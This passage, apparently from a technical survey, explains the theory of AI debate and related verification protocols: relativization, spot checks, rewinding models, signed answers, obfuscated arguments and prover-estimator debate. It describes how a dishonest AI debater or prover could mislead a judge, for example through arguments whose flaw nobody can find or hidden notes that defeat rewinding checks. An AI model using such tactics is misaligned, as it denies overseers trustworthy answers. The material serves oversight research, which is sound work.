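Irving sees some value in a high class. People are unreliable, and other things being equal, a scheme with a higher class should better help them notice a system's mistakes. But he doubts that R is the right result for market making. He suspects that a model that included practical obstacles, such as the limited supply of human data, would give a smaller class, though he has not worked one out. He also considers a scheme interesting only if its proof still works when the judge is a black box, a condition that the single-prover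 proof of IP = PSPACE fails.

### Using the ranking to choose a scheme

The ranking is most useful for separating imitation, at the bottom, from the schemes that assist the person. Imitation won't solve a task that the person couldn't do alone, so such a task requires some form of assistance. Among the assisted schemes, differences that the classes ignore are likely to matter more than differences in class.

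Oversight schemes also differ in how much they achieve with a few steps. If the judge can rank any pair of holiday destinations, a debate needs only two statements to find the best one, however many destinations there are. An amplification tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten levels for 1,024 of them. Irving and colleagues conclude that shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification, unless amplification also uses an adversary that learns to choose the sub-questions.

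Debate and amplification also differ in who has to find the crucial question. In ordinary amplification, the person or a model imitating the person has to find it, so a flaw that nobody thinks to ask about stays hidden. In debate, the opponent has a reason to look for the flaw. Amplification has an advantage when the answer depends on weighing many considerations. A person comparing two transit designs, for example, sees the answers on cost, reliability and risk side by side. A debate follows one line of argument, and Irving and colleagues are unsure whether this gives the right result when the considerations can't simply be added together.

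## Putting human judgment in the judge's place: oracles and relativization

In the debate theorem, the judge is a program, $H$, that anyone can read. In a real debate, the last step is to ask a person a question, and nobody has the program behind the answer. Complexity theorists model this with an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. The debate theorem stays true when the debaters and the judge can all consult an oracle, whatever its answers are, but IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles. So when the judge relies on a person's opinions, one prover can't simply replace the two debaters. Several papers since 2024 show when a single prover is still enough.

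### A person as a black box

Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns to write long legal contracts. Whether a passage is correct is a matter of human judgment, and paying someone to read a whole contract for one training label is too expensive. An ordinary program could do part of the checking by splitting the contract into clauses, asking for a verdict on each and combining the verdicts. The oracle $O$, a fixed function from questions to answers, represents the human judgment that supplies these verdicts. An oracle can also represent a laboratory experiment or the web.

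In this model, the right answer is whatever the program would output if the person answered all its queries, so the person's mistakes are part of the definition. If the person takes 9 to be prime, as in the earlier example, then the right answer for the number of primes below 16 is seven, and a protocol that establishes this has worked.

The model also assumes that the person always gives the same answer to the same question, whatever came before it, but real people don't. Whoever runs the protocol can measure part of this inconsistency by repeating questions in a different order and counting how many answers change.

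A theorem *relativizes* if, for every possible oracle, it remains true when all parties have access to that oracle. A superscript marks the oracle, so $\mathrm{PSPACE}^O$ is the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory if it can query $O$.

### Where sum-check breaks

In the earlier sum-check example, the verifier caught the liar by computing $x+y-xy$ at the point (20, 5), modulo 97. Suppose we replace "$x$ or $y$" with a person's verdict, $O(x,y)$, on a clause about a tenant's deposit. Here $x$ is 1 if the deposit is refundable, $y$ is 1 if the landlord has to give notice, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if the person considers the clause fair. The person can judge all four versions of the clause, but there is no version with $x=20$ and $y=5$.

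A polynomial that agrees with the person on the four versions does exist:

$$\tilde O(X,Y)=(1-X)(1-Y)\,O(0,0)+(1-X)Y\,O(0,1)+X(1-Y)\,O(1,0)+XY\,O(1,1)$$

At the verifier's random point, modulo 97, this becomes

$$\tilde O(20,5)=76\,O(0,0)+2\,O(0,1)+17\,O(1,0)+3\,O(1,1)$$

If the person objects only to the version with neither protection, the value is 2 + 17 + 3 = 22, the same as for "or". If the person also objects to the version with both, the value is 19. The verifier therefore needs all four verdicts to compute one value, and with 100 variables it would need $2^{100}$ verdicts. The prover could compute and report the value, but the verifier would then have to trust the prover at the step that is supposed to expose a lie.

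### Why no other single-prover protocol works for every oracle

Sum-check is only one protocol, and a cleverer one might avoid the problem. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, ruled this out. They considered a random oracle, which gives each string a yes or a no by the toss of a fair coin and then sticks to it. With probability 1 over the coin tosses,

$$\mathrm{IP}^O\neq\mathrm{PSPACE}^O$$

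Their proof uses the question "Is the number of $n$-bit strings to which the oracle answers yes odd?" A program with polynomial memory can decide this by asking about the strings one after another and keeping a single bit for odd or even. A verifier with one prover can't, as the case $n=100$ shows:

1. There are about $10^{30}$ strings. A verifier that asks a million questions asks about an average string with probability below $10^{-24}$.
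2. Take an oracle for which the number is odd. If the protocol works, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 2/3.
3. Reverse the oracle's answer for one string that the verifier hardly ever asks about. The number is now even, so the claim is false.
4. Let the prover carry on as if nothing had changed. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking about that string, so it still accepts with probability of nearly 2/3. A sound verifier would accept with probability below 1/3.

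Every verifier therefore fails on at least a third of the random oracles at each sufficiently large length, and the probability that it succeeds at every length is zero. ∎

Relative to a random oracle, a lone prover can't even establish every claim of the form "no certificate exists". A debate can settle such a claim in one turn, because Bob can refute it by naming a certificate if one exists. Chang and colleagues extend the result to several provers who cannot talk to one another, so MIP = NEXP does not relativize either.

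The failure depends on the gap between the two acceptance probabilities. If the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by any margin, the resulting class equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. This doesn't help a real verifier, because it might have to repeat the exchange exponentially many times to detect the difference.

How far the theorem applies to people is less clear. A random oracle has no pattern, so its answer about one string doesn't help predict its answer about another, whereas a person who objects to one unfair clause will probably object to a similar one. IP and PSPACE are also equal relative to some specially constructed oracles. The theorem rules out a single-prover protocol that works for every conceivable judge, but not one that exploits regularities in how people judge.

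### Why debate survives

Two debaters can help the judge settle the odd-or-even question with a single oracle query. They proceed as in the debate about primes, except that Alice states only whether the number of yes answers in each half is odd or even. After 100 halvings, one string is left, and the judge asks the oracle about it.

The general proof uses the same midpoint debate as before. Let $M$ be a program that uses polynomial memory and can ask $O$ questions of polynomial length. Alice and Bob narrow their dispute to one step of $M$. If that step is ordinary computation, the judge checks it against the rules of $M$, and if it is a question to the oracle, the judge asks the oracle the same question. It doesn't matter how the oracle arrives at its answers, because the induction treats each step as a single unit. In the other direction, the program that searches through all transcripts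 can call $O$ wherever the judge would. Debate therefore decides exactly $\mathrm{PSPACE}^O$ for every oracle $O$.

The proof for cross-examination also carries over. In the huge map example, the judge ran a short program to check that two countries share a border. That program can now consult a person, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

### The heuristic and its limits

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, drew a general rule from this contrast, which Chen and colleagues quote: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team compared what it takes to reach three classes with and without this requirement:

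| Class | Enough if the whole task is an explicit program | Enough relative to any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover, who may lie | two competing debaters |
| NEXP | two provers, who may collude but cannot communicate | two competing debaters, with cross-examination |
| RE | two provers who share entangled quantum particles | two competing debaters, with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

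RE contains every problem for which some program eventually confirms each yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. An example is whether a given program ever stops. The entanglement result dates from 2020. The pointers are the same device that extended amplification to R. The team considers the last row silly in practice, since no computer has unlimited internal state.

In every row, getting a result that relativizes requires an assumption about the provers' motives. The provers in the middle column may all be dishonest, while those in the right column have to compete, and the one on the correct side has to play optimally. The team left open whether cooperating provers could reach exactly PSPACE relative to any oracle.

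The team calls its rule a heuristic, partly because it has no exact definition of a result that does not relativize. It expects that somebody may find a useful exception, which would be welcome because methods that do not relativize are often stronger. The rule also applies only when the verifier is something like a person. If the verifier is a program, as in the work on models that prove their own answers, the algebraic methods can be used again. A result also needs more than relativizing to be useful. Giving everyone the same oracle models the limits of human insight, but debaters who can ask the oracle anything and compute without limit do not have those limits.

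*Algebrization* describes what IP = PSPACE still achieves in the presence of an oracle. The term comes from Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson. Guan and colleagues explain that a result algebrizes if it holds once the proof system also has access to a low-degree extension of the oracle, such as the polynomial $\tilde O$ above. For IP this means

$$\mathrm{PSPACE}^{O}\subseteq\mathrm{IP}^{\tilde O}$$

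The verifier could finish sum-check if it had a box that returns 22 for the point (20, 5). A computer that holds a small table of verdicts could serve as this box, but a person could not. MIP = NEXP also algebrizes.

### What an honest opponent is worth

Debate relativizes, but only by assuming that one debater argues for the right answer. Someone who doubts every available AI system may find that too much to assume. A single prover might still save the judge work on tasks of ordinary size, because the theorem by Chang and colleagues concerns questions about exponentially many strings, while a contract has a limited number of clauses.

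Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved a limit on checking computations that use a random oracle. (ROM stands for the random oracle model.) For every reasonable time bound $t$, some computation takes $t$ steps with a random oracle, and no single-prover protocol lets the verifier check it with a number of questions to the oracle that grows more slowly than $t$. The verifier could run the computation without a prover using at most $t$ questions. The result holds even if the exchange has many rounds, the verifier can take far more than $t$ steps, and cheating provers have limited computing power. When the computation doesn't use an oracle, known protocols check $t$ steps in time that grows only like a power of $\log t$.

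A second version of the theorem covers claims that a certificate exists. In this version, the prover has to send a number of bits proportional to $t$, so the protocol saves little over sending the certificate itself.

A contract with 10,000 clauses that is acceptable only if the person approves every one shows why. Suppose one clause is bad and the prover claims that all are fine. A judge who asks about 100 random clauses has a 1% chance of finding the bad one, and needs to ask about 5,000 for an even chance. In a debate, if Bob is honest, he names the bad clause and the judge asks only one question.

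### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only computations that are *ε-robust*, meaning that the output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Checking a contract for a single fatal clause is not robust, but checking whether most of its clauses are in plain English often is. If only 3,000 of the 10,000 clauses are in plain English, a prover who claims a majority has to misreport at least 2,001 of the oracle's answers, just over 20%. The chance that 20 random checks miss all of them is about $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%.

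Spot checks work only if the prover cannot decide where to lie after seeing which entries the judge picks. The simplest protocol prevents this with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and sends a short fingerprint of its list of questions and answers.
2. It proves, by a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the list leads to the claimed output.
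3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle.

If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. All the checks miss them with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%$$

Repeating the protocol makes the error smaller. The guarantee covers only provers too weak to find two lists with the same fingerprint.

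Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the verifier. If later questions depend on earlier answers in $d$ layers, the verifier needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ questions, and its running time grows with the size of the computation. Layers make checking harder because a false early answer changes which questions the program asks later. The prover therefore has to start by sending checksums of its answers in every layer, which commit it to one set of answers.

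Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn isn't worth much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. This doesn't help with the contract that a single clause can spoil. If five people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, there are 50,000 answers, and three false ones are enough to reverse the verdict on the bad clause. The computation therefore tolerates only two, so ε is 0.00004 and $2/\varepsilon$ is 50,000 questions, which is all of them. Repetition protects against random errors, but a lying prover places its errors where they change the verdict. Chen and colleagues list a precise theory of which tasks redundancy can make robust as an open problem.

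### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' other restriction requires the oracle $O$ to be a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at points such as (20, 5). One question is then enough, even when a single wrong answer would change the computation's result.

The prover finds a polynomial $G$ whose values $G(1), G(2), \ldots$ are the computation's questions to the oracle. It also computes $F(z)=O(G(z))$, whose values at the same points are the answers. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then draws a random point $u$, gets $G(u)$ and $F(u)$ from the prover, and asks the oracle whether $O(G(u))=F(u)$. If the prover changed even one answer, $O(G(z))$ and $F(z)$ are different polynomials and agree at very few points. Like the fingerprint protocol, this one relies on cryptography.

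Any database can be turned into an oracle of this kind, as long as something the verifier trusts computes the extension, but a person's opinions cannot. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which might eventually capture some of the regularity in human judgment.

### Rewinding the model

A developer who runs an AI model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first. Guan and colleagues use this ability to build a proof system they call a *rewindable interactive proof*. It resembles cross-examination of copies but needs no opponent.

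Their protocol also requires a robust computation. The prover records the entire run, including all the oracle's answers, in an error-correcting code, but doesn't send the record to the verifier. To read each symbol, the verifier restores the prover to its state when the record was completed and asks for that symbol.

The restoring forces every reply to come from one fixed record. Without it, a prover that falsely claimed a majority could answer each spot check truthfully and shift its lies to unchecked entries. The verifier then tests whether the record leads to the claimed output and asks the oracle a random sample of the record's questions.

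This replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because AI systems are casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite the AI results on the exponential time hypothesis and a faster algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. That algorithm works only if those results are correct. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier can check any number of runs in time that depends on the input, the output and ε, up to logarithmic factors.

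The protocol was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that takes six pixels of an image as input and correctly classifies 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each circuit queried the oracle on many views of one image and output whether it classified more than half of them as a given digit.

| Views in the circuit | Questions the verifier asked (median) | Verifier's time, compared with running the circuit |
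|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| about 1 million ($2^{20}$) | 76 | 4 times as long |
| about 67 million ($2^{26}$) | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of questions barely changes because it depends only on ε and the permitted error. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, and the probability that the sample missed all the false answers had to be at most $2^{-41}$. With $\varepsilon=0.31$, this takes 77 questions, since $0.69^{77}$ is just below $2^{-41}$. The largest circuit asked about 840,000 times as many questions as the verifier. Running the prover took around 60 times as long as running the circuit directly.

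Guan and colleagues point out that the experiment is an easy case. They used only images for which the smallest circuit gave the right digit and was at least 1/8-robust. More importantly, a verifier without a prover could estimate a majority vote just as well by asking about a similar number of random views. The protocol is needed only when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment did not include such a computation.

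Rewinding fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not restore, such as a file or another running copy of the model. The verifier can test for this by restoring the same state several times, including the random numbers, and sending the same message each time. Different replies would point to outside memory or to rounding differences, which were also a problem for Verde. Identical replies are weaker evidence, because a model with hidden notes could choose to use them only when it mattered.

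### Signed answers and private data

The impossibility result holds because a verifier can confirm an oracle's answer only by asking the question again. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, remove this obstacle with digital signatures. Whoever operates the oracle signs each question together with its answer, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short cryptographic argument that it holds a complete record of a run in which every signature is valid. The verifier checks this argument without querying the oracle. The method works for every computation, including the contract with one fatal clause, provided secure hash functions exist.

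The signer must be honest and keep the key secret. Trusted hardware can sign for a database or an AI model. A physician or a laboratory would sign their own findings. If the key leaks, a prover can forge any verdict, and its proofs look the same as they did before the leak.

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. In one of their examples, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and a prospective partner wants evidence that it passes certain laboratory tests, but the developer doesn't want to reveal the molecule. A *zero-knowledge* proof would convince the partner that the molecule passes without disclosing anything more. Ordinary computations have such proofs, but Chiesa and colleagues show that some computations with an oracle have none, even if the verifier may work much longer than the computation takes.

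Their proof uses an enormous table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each of $m$ tests. The entries are random bits, and 0 means a pass. There are $2^m$ rows, and each passes every test with probability $2^{-m}$, so with probability of about 37% no molecule passes them all. The prover claims that one does. Now compare two situations:

- *The claim is true.* Row $w$ contains only zeros, and the honest prover, who knows $w$, convinces the verifier.
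- *The claim is false.* No row contains only zeros. A cheating prover picks a random row $w$, pretends that it does, and sends exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent.

The verifier must accept in the first case and reject in the second, but it gets the same messages in both. The only difference is in row $w$, so it has to ask about that row. To ask about a molecule it must know which molecule it is, and that was the secret. ∎

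The result rules out even a much weaker form of privacy, which lets the verifier learn a lot about the molecule as long as it cannot recover the whole structure or find another structure that passes.

Debate doesn't help here. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can tell the judge what it is. If only one knows it, the other debater and the judge are together in the position of the verifier above, and jointly learn the secret. Signed answers do work, because the partner can check the laboratory's signature without submitting the molecule for testing again.

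### Choosing among the routes

| Route | What it assumes | Questions the judge asks | Work for the honest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint debate | one debater argues for the right answer and plays well | at most one | both debaters run the whole computation |
| Fingerprint and spot checks | an ε-robust computation; secure hash functions | $2/\varepsilon$ per run | polynomial in the size of the computation |
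| Spot checks without cryptography | an ε-robust computation | roughly $d/\varepsilon$, for $d$ layers of questions | polynomial |
| Low-degree oracle | an oracle that answers at meaningless points; cryptography | one | polynomial |
| Rewinding | an ε-robust computation; no memory outside the saved state | about $1.8/\varepsilon$ per run | proportional to the size of the computation |
| Signed answers | an honest signer with a secret key; secure hash functions | none | polynomial, and the signer answers every question |

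When a single detail, such as one illegal clause, can decide the result, spot checks save no work, and the remaining options are to rely on an honest opponent or an honest signer. When the result is a broad tally or an average, a developer who controls the model's hardware can use rewinding and doesn't need to trust any model. A company buying answers from an outside provider can't rewind the provider's model, so it would need another protocol, such as spot checks with or without cryptography.

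The last column doesn't include all the human work required when the oracle is a person. In all the single-prover protocols, the honest prover needs the oracle's answer to every question in the computation. If a person has to supply 10,000 verdicts to the prover, the protocol has saved no human work. Signed answers always require the signer to supply every verdict, so they make sense mainly when the signer is a machine or when one signed record can convince many judges.

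In the other protocols, the prover could predict the person's answers instead of asking, but its predictions would have to be very accurate. If 1% of them are wrong, a sample of 76 contains at least one wrong prediction with probability about 53%, and the verifier then rejects a correct result. Wrong predictions are even more harmful in debate, because a dishonest opponent would look for them and steer the judge to one.

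Every protocol in the table also requires the judge to have a description of the computation, including which questions to ask the person and how to combine the answers. Nobody can write that description for many of the tasks people most want to give AI systems. Chen and colleagues call this an open problem for single-prover proofs, and the debate theorem has the same gap, since someone has to choose $H$ before the debate begins.

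## Limiting the debaters' computing power

In the PSPACE theorem, an honest debater may have to follow a run of $2^{100}$ steps to name its midpoint or find the false half. Nobody expected real debaters to do this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a more modest hope that AI debaters would understand hard problems in some compact way and unpack only the parts the judge needed to see. The debates they ran between people, reported in 2020, undermined this hope because a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find.

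### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits, the product of two secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is itself prime. Bob can run a fast test which shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice argues as follows:

1. If the number were not prime, it would have a prime factor below its square root.
2. She divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges.
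3. For each range, she claims that it contains no factor.

Exactly one of the 1,000 sub-claims is false. Bob knows this, but neither he nor Alice knows which one, because that would require knowing roughly where the factor lies. If Bob guesses correctly, Alice divides that sub-claim's range into 1,000 smaller ones, and he has to guess again. Picking the right range every time would give him the factor, and nobody has published a feasible way to factor numbers of this size.

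An argument like this is *obfuscated*. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but only a few of the argument's many steps are wrong, and neither debater can find them with feasible effort. The judge can't reject every such argument, because an honest one may look the same. If Bob presents a long proof that his test is reliable, Alice can reply that some step in it must be wrong, although she can't say which. Any step the judge checks in Alice's argument will almost always be correct, as every step in Bob's is.

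Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because Bob might convince the judge that errors in his proof would be much easier to find than factors. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, such as the one about the iceberg. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way.

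In logic, this can be done exactly. To defend a false claim $X$, Alice picks a statement $B$ that nobody can easily verify, and makes two claims:

$$C_1:\; B \to X \qquad\qquad C_2:\; C_1 \to X$$

Together they imply $X$. Only $C_1$ is false if $B$ is true, and only $C_2$ is false if $B$ is false, so Bob must know whether $B$ is true to say which claim is wrong. Alice can then replace each claim with two new ones, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

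Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest gap between the debaters' confidence in any of its final claims was 100% versus 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Experts can be right without having a short argument that a layperson could follow, because they rely on concepts and instincts from experience. Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem, because it exposes debaters who change their story and Alice doesn't need to change hers.

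Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be small enough to search, or so robust that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They expect debaters limited to polynomial time to establish only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the program that checks the certificate may toss coins. Later protocols have used both kinds of argument.

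### Writing out the whole computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider arguments that are short enough for the debaters to go through in full. In a *doubly-efficient* debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs far less. As before, an oracle represents human judgment. The protocol decides a problem if there are constants $c > \tfrac12 > s$ such that:

- when the right answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does;
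- when the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps this probability to at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

The time limit applies only to the honest strategies. A dishonest opponent loses even with unlimited computing time, which makes precise the idea that lying should be harder than telling the truth. If the person always answers the same question in the same way, the honest side wins every time, so $c=1$ and $s=0$.

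In the protocol that demands least of the judge, Alice writes out the whole computation:

1. Alice lists every step, including her predictions of the person's answers.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it. If the step is a human judgment, the judge asks the person that one question.

Suppose the question is whether at least four of a contract's five clauses are in plain English. The true number is three, but Alice claims four.

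| Clause | Alice's verdict | Alice's running total | True verdict | True running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 2 | no | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | yes | 2 |
| 4 | no | 3 | no | 2 |
| 5 | yes | 4 | yes | 3 |

Bob does the computation himself and finds the first entry where Alice's list differs from his, which is her verdict on clause 2. The judge asks the person about that clause, and Alice loses. If Bob had named her total after clause 3, he would have lost. That total is wrong, but it follows correctly from her earlier entries, which is all the judge checks.

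The same method works for any computation. If Alice's list ends in a wrong answer, it contains a wrong step, because a list of correct steps ends in the right answer. The first step that differs from the true run is wrong, because every step before it is right. If Alice is honest, her list contains no wrong step for Bob to name.

The table gives the resources needed for a computation that takes $T$ steps, uses $S$ bits of memory and includes questions of length $l$ to the person.

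| Protocol | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Questions to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint debate (Theorem 5.1) | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Alice writes out every step (Theorem 5.3) | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| The same, for checking a solution that Alice supplies (Theorem 7.1) | $O(T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |

The debaters' time includes a factor of $\log T$ for keeping track of the position in memory. Theorem 7.1 omits this factor, although the protocol is the same. For a computation with a million steps and 100,000 bits of memory, the judge in the midpoint debate reads about 20 midpoints, or two million bits, whereas the judge reads only the disputed step when Alice writes out every step.

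The midpoint debate is the same as in the PSPACE proof, except that $T$ is now polynomial. An honest Alice can therefore run the computation once, and an honest Bob can find the false half by running it too.

Theorem 7.1 comes closest to how people would want to use AI systems. A researcher might ask whether caffeine improves students' learning, and Alice would supply a plan for answering the question and a justification of the plan. The computation is the procedure people would use to check her work. Alice chooses the argument, but she can't obfuscate it, because Bob has time to go through all of it. Her argument about RSA-2048 would not fit this format, since she would have to write out an astronomical number of ranges.

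During training, the debaters predict human judgments and only the judge's questions go to real people, so each debate takes the same amount of human effort however long the computation is. After training, the debates continue without people, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### What a written transcript leaves out

These theorems cover only computations with a polynomial-length transcript that people could check in full, given enough time. The PSPACE debate is not limited to these computations.

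AI models may often exceed the new limit. For example, a model that has learned a language from billions of sentences may recognise a bad translation at once, but justifying this to someone who doesn't know the language might require referring to a large share of those sentences.

Expanding only the disputed part of the argument shortens the transcript, but it lets Alice use an obfuscated argument again. Suppose a model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and justifying each of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full transcript has a million steps. If Alice first lists her 1,000 steps and then justifies only the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. Alice can still use an obfuscated argument because Bob has to know which of the first 1,000 steps is false.

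### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives Bob the easier task of estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each. His estimate for one may depend on whether others are true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
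4. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the procedure.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous estimate for the claim they are meant to support. Alice gains if the new estimates are off in the direction she predicted and loses if they are off in the other. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with their own verdict. The stakes grow each round, so one late success can outweigh all earlier losses.

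Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that if nine are true, the tenth is false. These estimates are consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. Alice can't tell whether 90% is too high or too low for the sub-claim she picks, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using computing power comparable to hers. The bound on his extra work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so that number must be small.

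Now suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Alice is honest. Bob can give the same estimates. He is off by 100 percentage points on the whole claim but by only 10 on each sub-claim, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them. An honest Alice can be sure of a reward only if her argument is *stable*: if the probability of each sub-claim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the whole claim must be off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$ for some small number $\rho$. In this example $\rho$ is 10.

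Without a stable argument, the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. A key assumption is that there are no obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest debater could use them to force a draw in earlier protocols. With prover-estimator debate, they expect questions without stable arguments to get no answer rather than a false one.

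In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. It excludes mathematical proofs and any other argument in which every step has to be right. She thought one could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest ones among them. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

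It is an open question how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, and Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had made too little use of such evidence. The protocol also requires Bob to know what Alice knows. Irving accepted that a stronger or very different Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against.

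### Rejecting arguments that depend on one detail

Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works on every question and makes honest play the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The protocol covers the same stable arguments, but it lets Bob object if an argument is unstable.

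They measure stability by *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of query complexity. Alice gives a yes or no answer to each sub-claim, and a rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote, combines the answers. A set $B$ of answers is sensitive if reversing all of them changes the result. Bob gives each answer $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

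$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive set } B$$

The debate has $d$ levels and a limit $\rho$ on the sensitivity.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and answers each. If the rule doesn't turn these answers into her original one, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
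4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and it becomes the new question.
5. After $d$ levels, the judge compares Alice's answer to the last sub-claim with the person's verdict. Alice wins if they agree.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them, 66 papers, do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 yes answers are false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they work with fractions instead of whole papers. Even if Bob can't tell which answers are false, he has about a one-in-four chance of hitting a false one by picking one of the 66 at random.

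If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a false answer about any one of those 50 would change the result, so the sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

| Rule and Alice's answers | False answers needed to change the result | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one paper; she names one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
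| majority; 99 of 99 | 50 | about 2 | about 8 |
| majority; 66 of 99 | 17 | about 4 | about 64 |
| majority; 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| all papers; 99 of 99 | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The last column shows about how many debates it takes, on average, to catch a false claim if the argument has the same form at each of three levels. The full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ final sub-claims, or leaves, but with a sensitivity of 4, about 64 trials are enough. In general, Alice loses each debate about a false claim with probability at least

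$$\rho^{-d}$$

To prove this, suppose Alice's answer at some level is wrong. Correcting all her false answers to the sub-claims would change the result, so those answers form a sensitive set with a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. Her answer at the next level is then wrong too. If this happens at all $d$ levels, the person's verdict contradicts her. ∎

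With $\rho^d=64$, the chance of catching a false claim at least once is about 63% in 64 debates and 99% in 300. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss in the repeated debates is enough to reject her claim. But a loss doesn't prove her answer is false. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her answer is true, but she still loses unless she finds other evidence.

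An honest Alice needs to answer only the sub-claims on the path that Bob chooses, at most 297 over three levels. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters would work through all 970,299 leaves. Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument but, unlike in the PSPACE debate, he doesn't have to know which answers are false.

In the debate about RSA-2048, all 1,000 of Alice's ranges have to be free of factors, so the sensitivity is 1,000 and Bob objects. She could instead halve the range, which would reduce the sensitivity to 2, but after three levels the disputed range would still be an eighth of the original and far too large for the judge to check. The limits on sensitivity and on the number of levels are both necessary.

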